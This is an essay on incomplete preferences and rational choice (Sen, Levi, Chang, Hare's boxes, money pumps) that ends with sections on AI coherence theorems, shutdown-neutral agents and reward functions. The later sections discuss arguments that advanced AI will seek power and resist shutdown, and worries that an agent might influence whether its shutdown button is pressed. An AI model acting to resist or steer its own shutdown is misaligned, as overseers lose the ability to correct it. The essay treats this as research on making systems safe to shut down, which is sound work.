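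Rabinowicz can separate the two relations because, on his account, options are incomparable when reason forbids preferring either one and forbids indifference. But a utility function always ranks one option higher or ranks them equally. If each permissible state of mind is represented by a utility function, reason never forbids all three attitudes, and no options are incomparable. He can represent incomparability only by also permitting states of mind with gaps in their preferences. That is reasonable, but we must then decide in advance which gaps reason requires and which it merely allows, because we can't learn this from the chooser's preferences.

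The set doesn't show how many values are at stake either. The functions in the example are different weightings of money and fulfillment. None ranks careers by money alone, because that would take a weight of 1 on money, which lies outside the set. Monists and pluralists can both have complete or incomplete preferences, so representing the preferences of either may take one function or many.

A set of utility functions describes Anderson's modes of valuation even less well. In the earlier example, a son would rather not visit his mother in the hospital. Suppose that visiting ranks higher on functions that give his comfort little weight, and staying away ranks higher on functions that give it more. Under the unanimity rule, he then has no preference. On Anderson's theory, however, he should visit. If no function gives his comfort any weight, he visits, but he also has no reason to turn off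 an unpleasant television program. To get both results, we must count his comfort in the choice about television but not in the choice about visiting. A single utility function could do this if we redescribed the outcomes, and having several functions makes it no easier.

A defender might assign a utility function to each mode, such as love or use. A preference would then require the functions to agree. Suppose the family from the earlier example could exchange their dog for one that guards the house better. The function for love would rank keeping the dog higher and the function for use would rank the exchange higher, so the family would have no preference. This is the wrong result on Anderson's theory, which gives the family no reason to make the exchange.

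## Choosing when no option is best

The unanimity rule gives the chooser no preference between law and music, but she still has to do something. Sen (1997) pointed out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may have to choose even if they haven't finished judging. A theory of rational choice for people with preferential gaps must therefore specify what they may choose when no option is at least as good as all the others.

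### Optimal and maximal options

Let S be the menu of available options and ≽ the chooser's preference relation. Sen distinguishes two sets.

- The optimal set contains each x in S such that x ≽ y for every y in S.
- The maximal set contains each x in S such that y ≻ x for no y in S.

An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. Every optimal option is maximal, because if x ≽ y, the chooser doesn't strictly prefer y to x. If her preferences are complete, every maximal option is also optimal, because x ≽ y whenever she doesn't strictly prefer y to x. So the two sets differ only when she has preferential gaps.

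Suppose the menu contains law, law with the raise, and music. The optimal set is empty, because neither music nor law with the raise is at least as good as the other. The maximal set contains both of them but not law without the raise, since she prefers the better-paid version. The donkey that starves between two haystacks in the old story may be unable to rank them, but each is better than starving, so both haystacks are maximal and starving is not.

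Sen holds that a person may choose any maximal option. He calls this maximization, although it demands less than the maximizing model does. A finite menu always has a maximal option as long as the chooser's preferences don't run in a circle. Sen also showed that we can describe someone who follows his rule as if she were choosing optimal options, if we treat maximal options as equally good whenever she can't rank them. But this description misrepresents her preferences. When she can choose only between law and music, it treats them as equally good, and it does the same for music and law with the raise, although she prefers law with the raise to law without it.

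### Whether being no worse is enough

Chang rejects Sen's position, which she calls maximalism, and defends comparativism, the view that only facts about how the options compare can justify a choice. Options on a par are comparable, so comparativism allows a justified choice between them. But if two options are incomparable, there are no such facts, and a person can't be justified in choosing one over the other.

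Chang argues that comparativism gives a tidy account of how the value of options bears on what people should do. When one option is better, a rational person chooses it. When two are equally good, she *picks* one, a term Chang takes from Edna Ullman-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. Picking is arbitrary, but reason supports it, because the person's reasons justify taking either option. When two options are incomparable, her reasons give her no guidance about which to take, and she can only *plump* for one, as someone who has just ended a long fast might plump for the nearest meal. Chang thinks that plumping falls outside practical reason altogether.

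Chang also tries to explain why maximalism seems plausible. The law permits people to brush their teeth two or three times a day because it doesn't regulate tooth-brushing. She suspects that maximalists think practical reason likewise permits whatever it doesn't rule out. But practical reason covers every intentional action, so no such action can be justified merely because it falls outside practical reason's scope.

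This diagnosis doesn't fit the careers. The law gives nobody a reason to brush either twice or three times, but there are strong reasons both to become a lawyer and to become a musician. Raz holds that such reasons make both careers eligible, and that the person's will then settles which one she takes. A maximalist can therefore say that an option is justified if there is good reason for it and no better alternative. Reason also rules out some options even when it leaves others unranked, since she should not take law without the raise. If she then takes music, she hasn't ignored any reason, so it is hard to see what justification she lacks.

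According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nien-hê Hsieh argues that even comparativists have no grounds for rejecting Sen's rule. John Finnis holds a view close to Raz's, that a person has reasons for each option and only her choosing settles which one she takes. Donald Regan objects that if her reasons don't settle her choice, it is something that happens to her rather than something she does, and so is unintelligible even to her. Regan's demand seems too strong, because a shopper's reasons don't settle which of two identical tins of soup to take and nobody finds her choice mysterious, though he could answer that it doesn't matter which tin she takes.

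Jitendranath (2024), in *Optimization and Beyond*, gives two further arguments against Sen. One concerns the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a prisoner in a Nazi camp can save one of her two children only by choosing which. Neither alternative ranks above the other, so Sen's rule implies that Sophie has a justified choice. Jitendranath finds this counterintuitive, because he takes a hard choice to be one in which no choice is justified, and he thinks Sophie's choice is hard if any is. But someone can think that Sophie would be justified in saving either child and still think her situation unbearable, because she must lose a child and the guard has made her choose which. The reason for saving each child is also the same, that it would save a child's life, so it isn't obvious that the case involves incomparable values.

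His other argument is about adding options to a menu. Suppose a person can make a justified choice from a menu, and could also make one between anything she would choose from it and some new option. Jitendranath claims that adding the new option can't then leave her without a justified choice. For example, a doctor who has diagnosed tuberculosis can still make a justified diagnosis after her nurse mentions Covid-19, provided she can decide between the two.

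Together with Sen's rule, this principle implies that nobody ever faces a hard choice in Jitendranath's sense. A single option is always maximal, and so is at least one of any two, so Sen's rule provides a justified choice from every menu of one or two options. Jitendranath's principle extends the result to menus of three, four and so on. Sen's defender could accept this, since choices could still be agonizing. Or she could reject the principle by pointing to someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. This person can choose easily from any pair, but no option is maximal when all three are available. Jitendranath thinks that such a person may treat the three as equally good and pick any of them. But it seems backwards that someone whose preferences run in a circle can choose rationally, while someone with a gap between two options can't.

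### Options that are best on some weighting

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule than Sen's, under which a rational person chooses only *admissible* options. An option is admissible if it is optimal on at least one permissible way of evaluating the menu. Jitendranath explains that Levi represents each permissible evaluation by a utility function and counts every weighted average of permissible functions as permissible too.

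Suppose a novelist has one free summer. She can finish her book (X), spend the summer with her children (Y), or take the manuscript on the family holiday and do neither well (Z). The options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for work and family, and any weight on work from 0.3 to 0.7 is permissible.

| Weight on work | X (10, 0) | Y (0, 10) | Z (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
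| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

Z scores higher than X at a weight of 0.3 and higher than Y at 0.7, so under the unanimity rule she prefers neither X nor Y to Z. Z is therefore maximal, and Sen permits it. But the scores of X and Y add up to 10 at every weight, so at least one of them is always 5 or more, while Z always scores 4. However she weighs her work against her family, she does better by devoting the summer to one of them, so Z is never optimal and Levi forbids it.

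Oddly, Levi's rule can make an option admissible in each of two menus but inadmissible when they are combined. Z is admissible when X is the only alternative, because Z is then best at 0.3, and when Y is the only alternative, because Z is then best at 0.7. Yet Z is inadmissible when all three are available. This violates Sen's property γ, on which an option chosen from each of two menus should also be chosen from the two combined. For example, if one of a university's best teachers of classical logic is also one of its best teachers of non-classical logic, she is one of its best logic teachers. Levi can reply that a novelist who gives work a weight of 0.3 has reason to choose Z over X only when Y isn't available, since the same weight favors Y when it is.

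Lotteries provide another argument for Levi's rule. A coin toss between X and Y has an expected utility of 5 at every weight, so the novelist prefers the toss to Z, and Z is no longer maximal once the toss is on the menu. More generally, if the menu is finite and the set of permissible weights has no gaps and includes its end points, any option the rule forbids is worse at every weight than some lottery over the others. People who are willing to decide by lot therefore have no reason to choose options like Z.

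However, the novelist may think it shabby to toss a coin over whether to spend time with her children. She may also want some of both work and family life, rather than a gamble that leaves her without one of them. A defender of Levi will say that if she cares about balance, the score (4, 4) undervalues Z, and we should correct it before applying the rule. This is redescription again, and it is reasonable if balance really matters to her.

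The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether Levi's verdict is still plausible if Z is only slightly worse than X in one respect and only slightly worse than Y in the other. Suppose Z scored (9, 9). A rule that looked only at work and family separately would exclude Z, since it is second best on each. But Levi also considers weighted averages, and at equal weights Z scores 9 while X and Y score 5, so his rule allows Z. It excludes only bad compromises, which in this example are options whose scores add up to less than 10. The rule can distinguish good compromises from bad ones only because the scores have units. A pluralist who denies that work and family can be measured in such units can use only the rule that looks at each separately.

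### Creating reasons by commitment

Sen and Levi both permit either law with the raise or music, and leave the choice between them to the chooser. Chang thinks that if the careers are on a par, the chooser can do more than pick one arbitrarily. In *Hard Choices*, Chang distinguishes *given* reasons, which come from facts outside a person's will, from *will-based* reasons, which a person creates by committing herself to something. When her given reasons are on a par, she can commit to some feature of an option and thereby give herself most reason to choose that option. For example, if two people with the same given reasons are deciding between law and philosophy, one might commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy and the other to the financial security of law, and each would then have most reason to pursue the career she committed to.

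A commitment in this sense doesn't need another person's acceptance, as a promise does, or bind the person later, as resolving to follow a plan does. She can commit to building a life with George and withdraw a moment afterwards if she can no longer stand behind it. Chang thinks she is also rational if she *drifts* instead of committing, for example by going into law because it is the safest path or would please her parents, without standing behind either consideration. She thinks many law students got there by drifting. In her view, people make themselves into particular rational agents by committing or drifting.

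We can picture a commitment as narrowing the range of weights. If the chooser commits to fulfillment and settles on a weight of 0.4 for money, music scores 6.4 and law with the raise 5.8, so she now prefers music. A passing mood might also settle her weights there, but Chang claims that commitment gives her a reason that a mood wouldn't.

Chang's argument for this has three steps. First, she claims that we can't explain committing in terms of beliefs, desires, intentions or plans, because it involves willing something to be a reason. Second, a person who wills something to be a reason presupposes that she can succeed, just as someone who stipulates what a word means presupposes that she can give it that meaning. Third, Chang finds it implausible that an outside principle gives people reasons on condition that they do something that presupposes they can create reasons themselves. So if commitments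 change people's reasons, the will must be the source of the change. The argument is persuasive about where such reasons would come from, but it doesn't establish that there are any, because a person can presuppose that she can do something and be wrong.

One objection is that Chang's criticism of Raz also applies to her. Raz says that when a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear makes it rational to choose it. Chang replies that if the want was relevant, it already counted when the person compared the fruit, so Raz counts it twice. If it wasn't relevant, he has changed the question. But the excitement of philosophy also counted when the careers were judged to be on a par, and committing to it seems to count it again. Chang's answer is that one fact can be two reasons if the reasons have different sources, here the value of excitement and the person's will. Raz can't give this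 answer without changing his view, because he doesn't think that wanting something is a reason to have it. Still, a critic may ask why committing can be a second source of reasons and wanting can't.

Anders Herlitz objects that theories like Chang's, on which people choose first by given reasons and then by something else, can violate contraction consistency. Suppose a woman can work at a small law firm, at a large law firm, or as a musician. The large firm is better overall than the small one, and music is on a par with both. She has committed to having free evenings, of which the small firm offers the most and the large firm the fewest. With all three jobs available, her given reasons eliminate the small firm, and her commitment then favors music over the large firm. If the large firm withdraws its offer, nothing eliminates the small firm, and her commitment favors it over music. Losing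 an offer she would have declined therefore makes her switch from music to the small firm. Herlitz adds that such patterns allow money pumps, but that further conditions on the second stage might prevent them. Chang might reply that people commit to features of particular options, not to a general test like "most free evenings". That would avoid this example but make commitments less useful as a guide to later choices.

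Commitments often concern how to treat something as well as which option to take. *The Implications of Incommensurability* (*Philosophy*, 2001) argues that agents with complex aims must respect some goods and not only promote them. Promoting a good means bringing about as much of it as possible, while respecting it means not acting against it, even to bring about more of it. Having several aims might make respect important because an instruction to promote both scholarship and friendship as far as possible gives no guidance when they conflict and have no common measure. A scholar can usually follow an instruction not to betray her friends, however much she writes. But requirements of respect can conflict too. Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, might have thought that either choice betrayed someone. The need for guidance also does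 not show that an agent *must* respect anything, since Sen's rule lets her pursue several aims by choosing any maximal option.

### A dollar in one of two boxes

Gaps are harder to deal with when the chooser doesn't know which option she will get. The philosopher Caspar Hare raised the problem in 2010. Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two boxes will hold a contract for the legal career and which will hold one for the musical career. He puts the contracts in the boxes, then adds a dollar to the left box. The chooser knows all this but can't see inside.

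| Coin | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Law and a dollar | Music |
| Tails | Music and a dollar | Law |

Hare argues that she should take the left box, or "take the sugar", because both boxes give her an even chance of law or music, and the left one also gives her a dollar.

Miriam Schoenfield concluded that the chooser may take either box, as did Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield. This answer rests on comparing the boxes under each result of the toss. If the coin landed heads, the left box holds law and a dollar, which is no better than music. If it landed tails, the left box holds music and a dollar, which is no better than law. The chooser can therefore be certain that the left box isn't better than the right, and nothing requires her to take it.

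The unanimity rule gives the same answer as Hare. Law scores 8 for money and 4 for fulfillment, and music scores 4 and 8. The right box has an even chance of holding either career, so its expected utility is 6 at every weight. Suppose that a dollar adds 0.1 to the money score, which is an exaggeration. The left box is then worth 6.04 when the weight on money is 0.4 and 6.06 when it is 0.6, so she prefers it. The result doesn't depend on these numbers. She prefers each career with a dollar to the same career without one, so by independence an even chance of the two careers with a dollar is better than an even chance of the two without.

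The rule gives this answer even though she has no preference between the contents of the boxes under either result. The function that gives money a weight of 0.4 ranks the right box higher if the coin landed heads, because that box then holds music, and ranks the left box higher if it landed tails. Before she knows the result, the gain and loss cancel out except for the dollar under every function in the set, so none ranks the right box higher. Once she knows how the coin landed, there is always some function that does.

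Those who reject Hare's answer can argue that people should usually defer to what they know they would think with more information, and she knows that if she looked inside the boxes, she would have no preference for the left one whatever she found. Defenders of the dollar can accept this for preferences and for judgements that two things are equally good, but it is less clear that she should defer to the absence of a preference, since having no view about two careers isn't a view she could adopt about the boxes.

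The unanimity rule required the chooser to prefer a coin toss between law and music to the job in arts administration, although she preferred neither career to that job. If Hare's opponents are right, she needn't prefer the toss, by the same principle that lets her leave the dollar. Rabinowicz defines "better" as what reason requires people to prefer. He sides with Hare and holds that one act can be better than another even when their possible outcomes are on a par.

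We can test the opposing principle by changing which career the coin puts in the right box. Suppose the right box held law on heads and music on tails, like the left box but without the dollar. The left box would then be better by a dollar however the coin landed, and both sides would agree that she should take it. The original right box gives her the same chances of the same careers as this one. To say that she may take the original, Hare's opponents must hold that it matters whether she would get music on heads or on tails, although she doesn't care about the coin. They can answer that it matters because it determines which career she would give up. But when she chooses, she doesn't know which career that is, and the chance of giving up each one is the same in both versions.

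## Whether incomplete preferences can be exploited

Hare's boxes raise a problem for preferential gaps within a single choice. The main argument that rational preferences must be complete is that someone with such gaps can also run into problems over a series of choices.

Suppose that A is the legal career, A− is the same career with a slightly lower salary, and B is the musical career. The chooser prefers A to A− and has a gap between B and each of them. She holds an offer of A, which she can swap for B, and she can then swap B for A−. She doesn't prefer A to B, so she may make the first swap, and she doesn't prefer B to A−, so she may make the second. If she makes both, she ends up with A−, although she could have kept A. Chang described this money pump in 1997.

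An agent with cyclic preferences has to make each swap in her money pump because she prefers it. The chooser here may lose, but she doesn't have to, since she can keep A, or take B and stop there. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and points out that it would be a poor way to make money, since the exploiter might only end up giving her B in exchange for A.

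A defender of completeness can answer that a possible loss is bad enough. An agent who is indifferent between A and B would prefer B to A− and refuse the second swap. If she instead has a preference gap between A and B, she may knowingly end up with A− when she could have kept A. Anyone who thinks such gaps are rational should be able to say what is wrong with that.

### Changing one's mind and sticking to a career

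According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome thinks that someone who chooses one career and later takes up the other on worse terms is puzzling only if she does not repudiate her first choice. Many people who switch careers do repudiate their first choice, but the chooser in the money pump has the same preferences throughout and knows about both swaps before she makes the first.

Hsieh argues that the reasons for having a career count against constantly switching. Someone who keeps switching has, in effect, neither career, and most careers succeed only with continued commitment. A person who takes up music may also come to care about it in a way that changes how much the reasons for law matter to her. These points explain why we rarely meet people who lose money by switching careers, but a money pump needs only two swaps, and someone could make both in one afternoon, before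 starting either career.

They also don't apply to goods that require no commitment. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley gives the example of a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may have no preference between them, and adding a dollar to the egg or taking one away may not change this. She could swap the egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar, without neglecting either.

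### Remembering what one turned down

The economist Michael Mandler has defended a simpler habit, status quo maintenance. A person with this habit keeps what she has unless someone offers her something she prefers, so she never makes the money pump's first trade, A for B.

However, the habit can make her miss a gain. Suppose the second swap would give her A+, the legal career with a raise. She prefers A+ to A, but she can reach it only through B, and she won't swap A for B. She can also miss a gain that is spread over two deals. Suppose two utility functions represent her preferences. Today's deal adds 3 on the first function and subtracts 1 on the second, while tomorrow's subtracts 1 on the first and adds 3 on the second. She has no preference about either deal alone, so she refuses both. But together they add 2 on each function, so she would prefer accepting both to accepting neither. To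 avoid missing such gains, she has to consider the whole sequence instead of one step at a time.

Thornley proposes a policy that takes the sequence into account: the agent never chooses anything she prefers less than an option she has already turned down. She can swap A for B, but she then refuses A− because she has turned down A. She doesn't prefer A− to B, so refusing it doesn't go against her preferences.

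Thornley argues that the policy never requires her to act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can predict her later choices. Suppose she turned down A and now faces a choice between B and C. She prefers B to C, but the policy forbids B because it is worse than A. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. So everything she could get by turning down A was worse than A, and since she could foresee this, she would not have turned it down.

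Without the assumption about foresight, the policy can leave her with no permitted option. Suppose she turns down A for B, the orchestra unexpectedly goes bankrupt, and she must choose between A− and unemployment. The policy forbids both because both are worse than A, which she turned down.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proposes a rule that avoids this problem. At each point, the agent considers the available plans that are acceptable. A plan is acceptable, roughly, if she prefers no other available plan to it. Among these, she picks one that was not worse than another of them at an earlier stage. Because the second step only selects among acceptable plans, the rule never requires her to choose against her preferences. After the bankruptcy, only A− is acceptable, so she takes it.

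Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if her preferences can't force her into a sure loss, and opportunistic if she never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when her preferences would permit it. When there is no uncertainty, agents are unexploitable if their preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, even if they never look ahead. Petersen proves that his rule also makes them opportunistic. The result extends to uncertain situations and to agents who reason backward from the choices they expect to make later. An agent who reasons backward without the second step can still lose.

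### Gustafsson's forcing pump

Gustafsson uses that kind of backward reasoning to build a money pump that he thinks forces a loss. He begins with a principle of precaution. If a person can either take A now or go on to choose between A− and B, and she doesn't prefer B to A, she should take A. Going on might leave her with something worse and can't get her anything she prefers.

He defends the principle in four steps. First, giving up A for a later choice between A− and B, and then taking A−, is irrational because she ends up with something worse than what she could have kept. Second, if a series of choices is irrational but the person's beliefs and preferences are rational, at least one of the choices must be irrational. Third, the second choice can't be irrational, because A is no longer available and she has no preference between A− and B, so the first choice must be. Fourth, whether the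 first choice is rational can't depend on what she happens to do afterwards, so it is irrational even if she goes on to take B.

Precaution protects her against the simple pump but not against a longer one. Let A−− be the legal career with a still lower salary, and B− the musical career with slightly lower pay. She again starts with A, which she can keep by refusing every offer, and she has a gap between each of these versions of law and each of these versions of music.

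| Stage | What she can take | The alternative | What a cautious chooser does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | Go on to stage 2 | Takes A−, since going on may bring A−− and can't bring anything she prefers to A− |
| 2 | A−− | Go on to stage 3 | Either, since going on will bring B |
| 3 | B | Go on to stage 4 | Takes B, since going on may bring B− and can't bring anything she prefers to B |
| 4 | B− | Keep A | Either |

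The table should be read from the bottom up, because she works out what she would do at stage 4 before deciding about stage 3, and so on. At stage 1, she accepts a lower salary to guard against her own later choices.

Thornley's policy blocks this pump too. If she refuses B at stage 3, she won't take B− at stage 4, so she will keep A. If she refuses A− at stage 1, she won't take A−− at stage 2. Refusing at stage 1 can therefore lead only to A or B. She prefers A to A−, and B is no worse than A−, so she has no reason to pay.

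Gustafsson discusses a similar policy, on which a person follows the plan she adopted unless she prefers to depart from it. He agrees that his argument would fail if rationality required people to follow this policy, but he doesn't think it does. Suppose she planned to keep A and has reached stage 4. Her only objection to ending up with B− was that she could have had B, which is no longer available. He compares the lost chance to have B to a sunk cost, and he can't see what would be irrational about taking B−.

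That may be right, but she can refuse A− without thinking it irrational, since she has no preference for it over B. If she knows that she sticks to her plans, she has nothing to guard against at stage 1. Gustafsson replies that his argument for precaution doesn't depend on what she believes she will do later. This seems to count against the argument, because choosing B over A is hardly reckless if she is certain that she will keep B. If she surprises herself and takes A−, we could say that each choice was reasonable when she made it, although together they turned out badly. Gustafsson rejects this, and also holds that only the remaining options matter at each stage. Anyone who wants to allow gaps in preferences has to deny at least one of his assumptions, and these two seem the best candidates.

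### Commitments that lead in a circle

Chang's theory of commitment could also protect the chooser from exploitation. If she commits to music, she has most reason to keep it and won't swap it for A−. But Herlitz found that such theories violate contraction consistency, and these violations create other money pumps, which can be worse than the original.

For the woman discussed earlier, given reasons favor the large law firm over the small one, while her commitment to free evenings favors music over the large firm and the small firm over music. If she starts with a job at the large firm, she will pay a little to swap it for music, a little more to swap music for the small firm, and more again to return to the large firm. On Chang's theory, she has most reason to make each swap, so this money pump is forcing.

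One way to prevent this is to require that her commitment produce a ranking that agrees with her given reasons wherever they rank two options. If she ranks music first, the large firm second and the small firm third, her choices cannot form a cycle. Chang might welcome this, but the agent then avoids the money pump by completing her preferences over the three jobs.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

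Writers on the dangers of advanced AI have used money pumps to argue that sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility. They claim that, according to certain "coherence theorems", any agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow *dominated* strategies, which are worse than some alternative in at least one way the agent cares about and better in no such way. They also claim that sufficiently advanced systems won't follow dominated strategies. Some of these writers then infer that such systems will seek power and resist attempts to shut them down.

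Thornley argues that no theorem shows that agents with incomplete preferences are liable to pursue dominated strategies. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker don't concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show that people with incoherent degrees of belief will accept bets that guarantee a loss, constrain beliefs but not preferences. The complete class theorem in statistics does concern dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money pumps provide arguments for completeness, but these aren't theorems because they rely on a disputed assumption about how agents choose.

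Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms also assume completeness. This is true of his arguments for transitivity, continuity and full independence, but not of his arguments against cyclic preferences and for a weak version of independence. An agent with incomplete preferences may therefore still have good reason to avoid some violations of the model.

Some critics replied that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem is too narrow. On a looser definition, any theorem counts if it shows that agents who avoid harming themselves in one specified way have some specified kind of coherence. This would justify the phrase "coherence theorem", but the prediction would still need a result about completeness in particular. Another reply was that an exploiter could swap the agent's goods for others she doesn't rank against them whenever this helped him, since she would have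 no reason to object. But an agent who prefers A to A− has a reason to object to two swaps that together replace A with A−, even if she has no objection to either swap alone.

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth offers a theorem about an agent in a world without chance that cares about the state of the world at some final time. The agent's action can depend on the time and the current state. This setting excludes Thornley's policy, under which an agent's choice depends on what it turned down earlier, unless the current state includes a record of the offers it refused.

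Others have questioned what would follow if the prediction were true. Critics were still pointing out in 2026 that a utility function can rank actions as well as outcomes, so an AI system could maximize utility by following rules or by caring only about a limited task. Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, recommends using several kinds of model for such systems, and suggests that working out their likely goals sometimes matters more than working out how they make decisions. This is a good reason not to expect too much of either side's theorems.

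### Acting as if one's preferences were complete

The policies that block the money pump might still change the agent's behavior so much that her gaps no longer make a difference. This matters to Thornley because he has proposed building AI systems with preferential gaps between being shut down at different times, so that they won't give anything up to bring about or prevent a shutdown. Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that agents with such gaps follow dominated strategies. Petersen's results count against this claim, but Wentworth then raised a different objection.

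In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth argued that an agent following Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences. He treated incomplete preferences as those of a committee of subagents, each with complete preferences, who approve a change only if it makes none of them worse off. In the earlier example, the subagents would agree to accept both deals, as would a single agent who gave their utility functions equal weight. Petersen replied that his results are about one agent with incomplete preferences and do not rely on subagents.

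Wentworth's point doesn't depend on subagents either. The reasoning about the novelist's options also applies to whole plans. If no lottery over the available plans beats the one an agent chooses, some permissible weighting ranks it highest, and anyone watching her carry it out could take her for a maximizer with those weights. Petersen's rule also permits plans like the novelist's bad compromise, which no weighting ranks highest, but only because it doesn't require the agent to consider lotteries.

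Petersen replies that an agent may not have had to choose what she chose. If a mule can't rank hay against water and walks toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. We can see the difference by comparing choices across situations. Suppose an agent may choose either A+ or B when the options are A, A+ and B. If we describe her as indifferent between A+ and B, we imply that she will take B+ when offered A+, B and a slightly better B+, but she may still take A+. Describing her as having a preferential gap between A+ and B predicts both cases correctly.

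This is convincing about the agent's preferences, but Wentworth worries about what the agent will do once it has chosen a plan. Another participant in the discussion asked about an agent that can take A or go on to choose between A+ and B. Petersen's rule lets it end up with A+ or B but not A, so it always goes on. The participant worries that if the A options are futures in which nobody presses the shutdown button and the B options are futures in which someone does, the agent will act in ways that affect whether someone presses it. Petersen concedes that gaps alone don't make an agent safe to shut down, and says that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements.

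Petersen's bounds on how far the gaps can close apply to agents who don't foresee all their later choices. The rule can close a gap only if new options appear. Suppose the chooser turns down A for B, expecting no further choice, and then someone offers her A−. She must now keep B, although she had no preference between B and A−. Petersen calls this narrowing of choice "trammelling" and proves that it has limits when options fall into groups, with every pair comparable within a group and no pair comparable across groups. The best option in each group then always remains open to her.

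Careers don't fall into such groups. In the example with scores for money and fulfillment, the chooser may at first take or leave any legal career with a money score between 6⅔ and 10. Suppose she has taken up music, unexpectedly receives offers from law firms scoring 8, 8.5, 9 and 9.5 for money, and declines each in turn. Under Thornley's policy she must now refuse any legal career below 9.5, and she will still accept any above 10, so she can take or leave only those between 9.5 and 10. From then on she behaves almost exactly like someone with complete preferences who thinks music is as good as a legal career scoring about 9.75. If the firms had never written to her, she might have accepted a legal career scoring 7.

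## What a single reward number leaves out

The musician who turned down several legal jobs ended up behaving almost as if her preferences were complete. Many AI systems start out that way because their designers train them to earn a high score, and any two scores are either equal or one is higher.

A single reward number can't represent a preferential gap, such as the one between the legal and musical careers. It also leaves out Anderson's modes of valuation, because it records how good a result is but not whether the system should respect what it is dealing with or merely use it. These omissions are independent, since a system could have gaps in its preferences and still treat patients and hospital beds alike, as things that affect its scores, or follow different norms for patients and beds and still rank every pair of options.

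### The reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that we can think of every goal as maximizing the expected total of such a number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions under which the hypothesis is true.

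We can model a goal as a preference relation over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and lotteries on histories. If the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, their theorem gives each history a utility. We can then reward the system at each step by the amount that step increases the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened, so a system with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

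A *Markov* reward depends only on the latest observation and action. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward represents a set of preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy the first four conditions and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. The fifth condition means that adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their values by a factor from 0 to 1 that belongs to that step. Suppose two histories are worth 10 and 4. Adding a first step with a reward of 1 and a factor of 0.9 makes them worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the difference shrinks from 6 to 5.4, which is 0.9 × 6.

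The hypothesis therefore fails for anyone whose goals contain gaps. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude that a reward function can encode only goals that involve neither incomparability nor incommensurability. They are right about incomparability, but an agent can have a utility function without thinking her goods share a unit, as the formalist replied to Chang. Abel and colleagues ask researchers to notice which goals reward excludes, not to give it up, and they credit it with many of the field's best-known results.

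Some reward fits whatever a system does, so a defender may answer that the conditions hardly matter. Any policy, meaning a rule that selects an action in each situation, maximizes a reward given only for the actions it selects. But we have to know the policy before we can write that reward, so it tells us as little about goals as calling every dinner guest a utility maximizer did. Someone who takes up music would get a reward for music whether she preferred it to the alternative, was indifferent between them, or had no ranking of the two.

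The trick also doesn't extend to goals that several policies would satisfy. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can capture, and gives efficient algorithms for finding one where it exists. In an example like one that Bowling and colleagues discuss, a robot must fold the napkins differently on two tables, and it may put fans on table one and roses on table two, or the reverse. If the reward depends only on the current table and how it is folded, and both arrangements earn the most reward, then fans must be a best fold at each table, so fans on both tables would earn the most too. We can solve the problem by letting the robot observe how it folded the first napkins, much as we solved the dinner guest's problem by redescribing the apple.

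### Weighted sums, limits and priorities

When a system has several goals, its designers usually add up the scores for each goal to get one number. Wang describes the planning software of a self-driving car, which scores each possible path for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, then combines the scores with weights and takes the best path. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and no one claims that the weights express a defensible view of how much safety is worth. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) is a reply to Sutton and three colleagues, who had argued that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk, and that methods with several rewards solve special cases.

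This is a good defense of the car's software, which has to keep choosing a path while the car is moving. Stopping to report that comfort and progress were hard to compare would be dangerous.

Adding can still exclude an option that people want. No weighting would make a system choose the novelist's compromise Z, which scores 4 for work and 4 for family. The problem is the adding, because a single number can select Z if we score each option by the lower of its two scores. X and Y then get 0 and Z gets 4. But the problem returns when a system earns its reward step by step. The value of another day with the children would depend on how the novelist had spent the earlier days, so a Markov reward would need a running record of them.

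Pareto methods use Pareto ranking instead of weights. They discard only options that rank below another, so they keep Z. Wang reports that Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for distributing donated livers in the United States. One rule ranked patients nationwide by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance. The researchers recorded total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and the severity of the cases treated, and left policymakers to choose among the rules that were not discarded.

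This is a sensible division of labor, but Pareto ranking doesn't distinguish a gap from indifference, so the surviving set doesn't show which of the remaining choices are hard. Wang complains that no later step in the software makes this distinction. Adding weights turns every pair into a ranking or a tie, and without weights the options stay in the set.

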